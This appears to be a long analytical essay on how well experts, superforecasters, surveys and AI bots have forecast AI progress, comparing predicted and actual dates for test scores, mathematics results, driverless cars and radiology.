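A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column shows each season's average as the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 60%.

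| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability where professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, so two equally good teams would usually finish further apart. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a modest lead for either side.

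In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

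### What Good Judgment disputes

A week after the institute's July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, published a reply titled *Not So Fast*. It argues that the institute compared improving machines with a one-time measurement of people who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and in a randomised trial, teams were more accurate than individuals.

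Metaculus's contest answers much of this, since its professionals forecast in 2026 and could talk to one another. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that people were winning by a large margin, which was true of the results up to mid-2025, but Metaculus published the much closer spring result in September. Neither contest tests how well AI revises a forecast over months as news arrives, because Metaculus scores the forecast in place when a question closes, and ForecastBench takes one forecast for each market question.

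Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. One model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the market index, and most AI systems do no better. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price they were given. But the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying alone can't explain either result. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right.

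After correcting for the 527 comparisons, Dominus found no entry that demonstrably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, which supports the claim that they are level with each other, but there is little evidence that either forecasts better than the market.

Good Judgment's best objection concerns the choice of questions. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can largely be answered from a climate database. Clients bring harder questions about new situations with little data. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters did better than the market. The test covered only a handful of decisions, and the company has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about sparse data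 remains unresolved.

The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its staff are also studying conditional questions, which are about what would happen if some other event occurred. Decisions about hospitals or licences usually depend on such questions. When the staff tested AI systems on them about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

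Alexander reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. AI systems that match human superforecasters at predicting elections may therefore be no better than them at predicting when AI will reach the next milestone in medicine or driving.

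### Who was too slow, and by how much

The table counts July 2026 as the date when AI matched the best forecasters, though Good Judgment would dispute this. LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' baseline, which is harder than matching it. The forecast dates could therefore prove too late by at most the amounts shown in LEAP's rows.

| Forecast | Date given | Date reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
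| Virology survey, median respondent | After 2030 | April 2025 | More than 5 years too late |
| Silver (2025) | 2035 to 2040 | July 2026 | 9 to 14 years too late |
| Cowen (2025) | 2026 to 2027 | July 2026 | On time |
| Institute's trend line (2025) | November 2026 | July 2026 | 4 months too late |
| LEAP superforecasters (2026) | 2028 | July 2026, for parity | Up to 2 years too late |
| LEAP experts (2026) | 2030 | July 2026, for parity | Up to 4 years too late |
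| LEAP public (2026) | 2033 | July 2026, for parity | Up to 7 years too late |

If AI doesn't clearly beat a live team of superforecasters until 2028, the LEAP superforecasters will have been right and Cowen too early.

Of the forecasts that gave a date, the trend line and Cowen's guess did best. The trend line is more useful because anyone could have checked the institute's method, but its success depended on which scores the institute extrapolated. Someone extending Metaculus's first four seasons would have predicted no parity at all, because the bots' score got worse between the first and the fourth. Metaculus's staff concluded at the time that there was no clear trend, which was fair given how wide the intervals were. The gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a period in which the site ran no contest against the professionals.

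The virology respondents had no comparable trend to extrapolate, because nobody had measured the human teams. When no trend exists, an easy remedy is to measure the human baseline first and give it to the experts along with the latest AI scores. Even with that information, the virology respondents might have named late dates, as the LEAP panel did with a published trend available.

### Why test scores are easier to date

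A test such as the virology one has fixed questions and a fixed human score. Researchers can run a new model on it within days, without involving regulators or patients. Analysts can plot models' scores over time and see how far they remain from the human score, so a forecaster only has to estimate how fast the scores will rise.

To predict when AI will match human judgment in the field, forecasters also need to know how a system will handle unfamiliar cases, how people will use it, and how long the evidence will take to gather. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed about 106,000 women and years of follow-up, and Waymo's cars had to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone could say much about deaths. Each of these factors adds a delay of uncertain length, so a forecaster could correctly predict when AI will match experts on a test and still be wrong by a decade about when it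 will match them in the field.

Expert forecasts about tests have been inaccurate, even though test results are easier to date. The virology respondents' forecasts were years too late on a question with an exact threshold, and the novices in the laboratory trial then did far worse than forecasters had expected. A planner who responded only to the first error, by moving every forecast five years earlier, would have made the second error worse.

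## How surveys and tournaments on AI progress turned out

The virology survey and the laboratory trial are too few to show whether forecasters usually expect AI advances too early or too late. Larger collections of forecasts give a better idea, and researchers have scored several since 2012, though most concern AI in general rather than high-stakes judgment.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

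*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, but the most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, most of them made before the 1980s, and they showed much the same pattern.

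The two researchers also tested the claim behind a popular joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rested on a mistake. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 lay predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. An entry of "expert authority" in that column meant that the forecaster relied on unexplained expert judgment, their own or someone else's.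 As a result, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction and noted that she could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Forecasters | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
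|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares people who were equally optimistic relative to their own group. Researchers working on human-level AI tended to predict it decades earlier than other AI researchers, who tended to predict it at least ten years earlier than people outside the field. This doesn't show which group is right, since expecting human-level AI soon may be what led people to work on it.

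### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

The 2016 ESPAI survey allows a better test because AI can now do many of its 32 narrow tasks. Levermore estimated that the experts' median answers implied AI would be able to do about nine of them by February 2023. He counted ten, so the experts had the overall pace nearly right.

The table gives the Brier score, where lower is better, for the experts' real dates and for the altered versions Levermore compared them with.

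| Change to the experts' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Everything 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Everything 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| Everything 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Everything 1.5 times later | About 0.26 |
| Dates dealt out among the tasks at random | 0.31 |

The last row suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks AI would manage first, although Levermore shuffled the dates only once. He found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. He concluded that people should trust the experts' later dates slightly more as a result, and expected a much clearer picture within another five years.

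### The same tasks after ten years

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that AI Impacts collected the 2016 survey answers between 3 May and 28 June. The median expert gave 28 of the 32 tasks an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so all 28 forecast dates had passed by the end of June 2026.

The ten tasks Levermore counted as done in 2023 were:

- winning at poker
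- grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects
- sorting very long lists
- writing simple Python code
- answering three kinds of factual question
- making a new video of a scene
- transcribing speech
- explaining moves in a game

The table covers the other 22. "Disputable" means a reasonable judge could decide either way, often because the survey question was only whether a leading lab could build the system within a year.

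| Task | Years to a 50% chance | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 7 | Done | Language models do this for most texts in common languages |
| Write a history essay that gets high marks at school | 7 | Done | Chatbots reached this level in 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 10 | Done | A humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in Beijing in April 2026 |
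| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 35 | Done | AI has since solved much harder problems |
| Handle telephone banking | 6 | Disputable | AI handles routine calls; the task also requires annoying customers no more than people do |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 8 | Disputable | Common in tests, less certain in every real setting |
| Learn a language from subtitled films | 10 | Disputable | No known attempt under the survey's conditions |
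| Read aloud like a voice actor | 10 | Disputable | Short clips fool most people; the task specifies an expert listener |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games | 10 | Disputable | A DeepMind program beat the usual human scores on 57 games in 2020, but there are more games |
| Compose a US top 40 hit | 10 | Disputable | AI songs have topped a smaller sales chart |
| Imitate a new song by a given artist | 10 | Disputable | Imitations fool many listeners; the task specifies experienced ones |
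| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | Disputable | Programs recover equations from simpler data |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | 20 | Disputable | Models have learned a rare language from a grammar book, which is easier |
| Write a bestseller | 30 | Disputable | No known case, but a lab might manage it |
| Devise and prove theorems for top journals | 50 | Disputable | AI proves them; people still choose many of the problems |
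| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | Not shown | Little serious effort |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 5 | Not shown | A 2019 program beat 99.8% of players, but not the very best |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 | Not shown | The best-known result took about two hours |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | Not shown | Robots fold clothes, but slowly |
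| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 8.5 | Not shown | Leading programs practise on millions of games |
| Play any new computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 10 | Not shown | No known result |
| Build any LEGO set | 10 | Not shown | No known result |

AI has therefore clearly done 13 of the 28 tasks that came due, and may have done another eight. Across all 32 tasks, the total is somewhere between 14 and 25. The experts' forecasts imply about 18 by June 2026, if each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are joined with straight lines and the resulting probabilities for that month are added up. That falls within the range, so the experts' sense of the overall pace still looks sound.

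The surveyed experts were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. They gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being done by 2026, so about eight should be done. AI has clearly done four of them (poker, grouping images, sorting lists and looking up facts), and telephone banking is disputable. It has not done the other four, which are laundry and three games. They gave the Putnam contest less than a 10% chance, and AI has done it. AI has clearly done six of the 13 tasks they expected before 2026 and seven of the 15 they expected in 2026, which is almost the same proportion.

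On these verdicts, the experts' Brier score after ten years is between 0.27 and 0.38, depending on how a judge settles the disputable tasks. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Levermore, who calculated a score of 0.21, now appears to have scored the survey at a time that favoured the experts.

Counting the games differently could reverse this conclusion. Five of the seven tasks that nobody has shown AI doing are games, and most leading labs lost interest in games after about 2020. A judge who believes a lab could win all five with a year's work would have to count them as feasible, which would lower the range to between 0.19 and 0.30. The experts would then look reasonably skilled. Nobody can check that belief unless a lab tries.

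The experts' median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, from running a race to writing Python. Like the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found, ten years may be what people say when they think something is possible but have no way to tell when it will happen. Forecasts that put nearly half the tasks in the same year could be right about how many tasks AI will be able to do by then, but they don't help anyone decide which to prepare for first.

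Later surveys did not clearly improve on the first. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers again in 2019, and the forecast date for an AI bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for human-level AI hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who answered in both years, that date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance. The reader who scored the 2016 survey at the same time as Levermore also looked at the 2022 survey. He found that ChatGPT reached, within months, several milestones that experts had put about five years away, and he suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky.

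### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error in these surveys concerns mathematics. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers. The median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Both are Millennium Prize Problems. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft statement on the future of Dutch mathematics, lists them among problems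 that researchers have resolved "with substantial help from AI systems".

The word "help" is open to dispute, because VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, and the respondents may have had in mind a machine working alone. But the median date would be right only if people had to keep doing this for nearly thirty more years.

LEAP's experts came closer, partly because their question was easier. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most about AI, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known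 answers and its ability to make new discoveries.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished problems that can be solved by steady work, whose solution dates people can estimate fairly well, from problems that need a new insight, whose dates nobody can forecast. Their leading example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. Because it had gone unproved for so long, they thought a proof was probably not close, but one came 14 years later.

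### The tournament of 2022

Surveys such as ESPAI don't reward people for being right, but the Forecasting Research Institute offered rewards in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century, and tried to persuade one another. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

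Four of the questions were about what AI would achieve. Three used standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

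| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. The size of the gap depends on the scoring rule. If the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are close, at 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters, but the logarithmic penalties are much further apart, at 2.5 and 3.8.

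Specialists answering in their own fields were more accurate than superforecasters about AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate questions help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. In both fields the specialists expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Their lead on AI may therefore come more from general optimism about technology than from knowledge of AI, but four related questions are too few to tell.

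The typical individual in either group failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the recent trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour simple rules, but the AI questions were the exception. Educated members of the public did far worse, with the average member scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

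The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Governments therefore can't settle whether AI will endanger people in 2080 by asking whoever did best on questions about 2024. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level general AI exists. The specialists gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

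### A one-year forecast by enthusiasts

The website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Its staff filtered the answers, leaving 421 respondents (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. About three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did.

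The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse the results.

| Measure | Value given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning projects (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
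| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, and a third was seven points too high. The respondents underestimated progress on the other two, by 13 points on computer tasks and 20 on hacking.

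The survey's timing affected the FrontierMath result. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. The median of 40% thus combines forecasts that proved too low within weeks with better-informed ones.

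Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the figure they were given by two or three, but that figure was partly out of date. Even tripling the true level of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which surprised even people who expected human-level AI within five years.

They also underestimated one danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. The virology survey's respondents made a similar mistake. The enthusiasts, however, expected public worry about technology to grow far more than it did.

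Views about the long run again made little difference to test scores. People who expected human-level AI later than 2030 scored slightly higher than people who expected it by then, but the gap could be due to chance.

### LEAP and Todd's scoring

LEAP lets analysts follow the same people over several years. When the institute published its first results in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. For most quantities, each expert gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. A typical expert spent about 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

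The experts expected slightly more progress than the superforecasters and clearly more than the public. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years before 2030.

Todd's October 2026 article compares many of these forecasts with what happened in the 18 months before it was published. He concludes that nearly everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public by the most and AI specialists by somewhat less.

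| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
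| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In the third row, the length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it.

Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress too soon, but in Todd's view only by a little. He says that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. The best-documented forecast that ran too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario that February in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate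 to about 75% in July. Software repair was among the slowest areas. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

Over 18 months, the most aggressive published scenario predicted test scores and revenue more accurately than the median researcher did. At three-quarters of the scenario's pace, something it placed two years ahead would take about two years and eight months. That eight-month error is small compared with the 2024 survey's 28-year error on mathematics.

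Todd's evidence for this is good, but his questions favour it in several ways. He wrote in October about forecasts for the end of December. Forecasts that are too low settle first, so his count has the bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. A count made in January 2027 will be fairer.

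As with the tasks in the 2016 survey, the outcomes of these questions also tend to move together, so five forecasts that were all too low are closer to one or two independent errors than to five. If AI progress had slowed in 2025, nearly all of the forecasts could have been too high, and the conclusions about superforecasters and company leaders would have been reversed.

Todd had also taken part in the debate he was scoring. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030, and he reports in his new article that even he underestimated the pace of progress. Readers can check his own misses, which he lists with their numbers, but they can't easily tell whether a different selection of LEAP's questions would have changed the result.

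Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and that there has been none. The lesson that everyone underestimated AI applies to test scores and company revenue, as does Todd's rule for company leaders. Leaders' dates for self-driving cars, which had to work safely on public roads, were often wrong by years.

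None of the forecasts in the table concerns a decision in which an error can injure someone. The closest LEAP forecast is about driverless ride-hailing, where progress has so far been slower than the panel predicted. The same panel had expected progress in mathematics to take years longer than it did.

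## Why some forecasts come too early and others too late

The LEAP panel's opposite errors about driverless taxis and mathematics are part of a wider pattern across medicine, driving and general surveys of AI. Forecasts of when AI would work independently or replace workers have tended to be too early, while in recent years forecasts of when it would match humans on tests have tended to be too late, though there are exceptions to both.

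| Threshold | Dates that came too early | Dates that came too late |
|---|---|---|
| Test parity | Laundry and three games in the 2016 ESPAI; *AI 2027* on software repair | The virology test, FrontierMath, famous mathematics problems |
| Field parity | No clear case | Most specialists asked in 2014 when they would trust a driverless car with their children |
| Independent operation | Every expired company date for driverless cars | Brooks's 2032 for San Francisco, if cars with remote help count |
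| Workforce replacement | Lyft's 2021 date; Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists | None yet |

The bottom row is lopsided partly because no employer has yet replaced most of its radiologists or taxi drivers, so analysts can't tell which forecasts are too late. The evidence on tests is firmer because AI has passed many of them, which shows whether those forecasts were too early or too late. Even for tests, the forecasts that proved too late are recent. Most of the forecasts of human-level AI that had failed by 2012 were made before the 1980s, and they were too early.

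In this pattern, the effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from the effect of who made the forecast, because most dates for driverless cars came from executives and most dates for tests came from surveys. Both seem to matter. Company leaders were wrong by months about test scores and by years about cars. For cars, the leaders' dates were too early, while the 2014 specialists' dates were mostly too late.

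### Why dates for whole jobs come too early

A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will match radiologists at reading scans, but applies that date to the whole profession, will be too early by however long AI takes to match them at their other tasks. Those tasks limit how much work AI can save. If AI takes over a share s of the hours in an occupation and the other tasks take as long as before, each worker can handle at most 1/(1 − s) times as much work. For example, if reading scans fills half of a radiologist's day, perfect software at most doubles what each radiologist can do, and a hospital with twice as many patients would still need as many radiologists as before.

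For example, The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, yet its number of radiologists has grown from about 260 in 2016 to over 400. Programming may be following the same pattern. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had expected to make software engineers obsolete. He says these companies still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. He argues that people still do the work between tasks because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI.

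This explains the forecasts about radiology better than those about driving. Taxi drivers spend most of their working time on one task, yet forecasts of when AI would replace them were still wrong by years.

Self-driving cars took longer than forecast mainly because much of the harm happens in rare situations that tests seldom include, such as a stopped school bus or a city full of dead traffic lights. Medical tests can have the same gap. If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 1,000, a test of 200 randomly chosen patients has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including nobody with it. Software that always misses the condition would usually make no errors on it in such a test.

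Tests can mislead about common cases too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor discuss the sepsis warning model that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in independent testing. The model used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctors' diagnosis.

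However, rare cases can't explain all of the delay. Waymo's cars already injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers, but they provide only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. The remaining obstacles include the cost of the cars and the time it takes to start service in each city.

Law, liability and payment rules can delay adoption even when the technology is ready. Medicare requires a physician to make the final reading of a scan, so even software that never erred would still need a radiologist's signature. But rules don't explain the missed dates in driving. Arizona allowed companies to run driverless cars well before Waymo opened its public service there in 2020, and the companies were not ready. Rules also change. In 2018 the FDA let software diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist, so a forecaster who had treated the law as fixed would have predicted too late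 a date.

The last cause is that the public mostly hears from people with money or reputation at stake. Some of them may shift their dates to suit those interests, but the forecasts the public hears would be biased even if everyone were honest. Suppose 20 people forecast the same event and their dates are right on average, with a standard deviation of eight years. The earliest date will on average be about 15 years too early, and it is the one most likely to make a headline.

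Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that technology forecasts overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. If technology forecasts as a whole aren't biased toward early dates, the bias among famous ones probably comes from which forecasts become famous. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the early forecasts, because Obermeyer and Emanuel, academics writing in a medical journal, also expected machine learning to displace radiologists too soon.

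### Why recent dates for tests come too late

Todd gives the clearest account of the opposite error, which he made himself. He blames two habits in particular and says he had corrected them by the end of 2025, after which his forecasts improved.

One habit was reading progress in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, Todd points out, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in points expects 10% to become 12%. A plain logarithmic scale stops working near the top, because a score of 60% can't double. Analysts therefore often use log-odds, which for a score p is

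ln[p / (1 − p)]

This number is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. On the FrontierMath test, the results look like this:

| | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 40.7% | 94% |
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

A forecaster at the end of 2025 who extended the past year's change in percentage points would have projected about 70% for September 2026. One who extended the change in log-odds would have projected 91%. The first projection would have been 24 points too low and the second three points too low.

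One test with three readings is weak evidence, and the method does not apply to every test. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too low on hacking and computer tasks but seven points too high on software repair. The choice of scale also can't explain why forecasts were too late for famous mathematics problems and the virology test, since neither had a series of past scores to misread.

Todd also tended to expect a partial return to older, slower progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Suppose an ability doubles once a year on the old trend and twice a year on the new one. After two years it will have grown fourfold on the old trend and sixteenfold on the new. Someone who assumes one and a half doublings a year will predict eightfold growth, half the true figure if the new trend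 holds.

That forecast may have been reasonable even though it turned out wrong. Someone who thinks each trend is equally likely to continue should forecast a figure between them, which will be too low if the faster trend continues. Todd's stronger criticism of himself is that he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. Superforecasters may have been especially prone to expect little change, because they earned their records on geopolitical questions, where things often stay as they are. The results of the 2022 tournament are consistent with this explanation, but four AI questions are too few to establish it.

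Forecasters also underestimated how much money would flow into AI. *AI 2027*, which most readers considered aggressive, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annual rate at about $65 billion. Revenue pays for chips and staff, which improve models, so a forecast that assumes too little money will give dates that are too late. But customers also paid more because the models had improved faster than expected, so underestimating revenue may be as much a result of forecasting late dates as a cause.

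Finally, people judge future systems by the faults of the ones they have used. This is partly why Todd gave AI low odds of solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The ESPAI surveys suggest that many forecasters judge future AI by the faults of current systems. A good forecast already allows for expected progress, so an ordinary year should hardly change it. But Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and respondents had apparently based their 2022 dates on systems that couldn't do what it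 did. Current faults are sometimes a good guide, though. Robots folded clothes slowly in 2016 and still do, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained far less from AI than forecasters expected.

### How accuracy falls with distance

These explanations come from only a few years of AI forecasts. Older long-range forecasts cover a longer period, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast said that automation would reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and because hardly anyone had planned to check the results, forecasters had little reason to be careful.

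The most cited figures come from Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast distance on either side of the stated year. Sergey Brin's 2012 forecast of self-driving cars in 2017 fails this test because they did not arrive between mid-2015 and mid-2018. Kott and Perconti report the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those of 11 years or more. The fall is steep, especially since the rule gives distant forecasts a wider window, which lets a 20-year forecast be six years off and still pass.

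Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked at the time, commissioned a follow-up study from the same group, and the flaws in that study are a reason to treat the 14% cautiously. The group treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the group marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser also doubts the random-guess baselines used in both studies.

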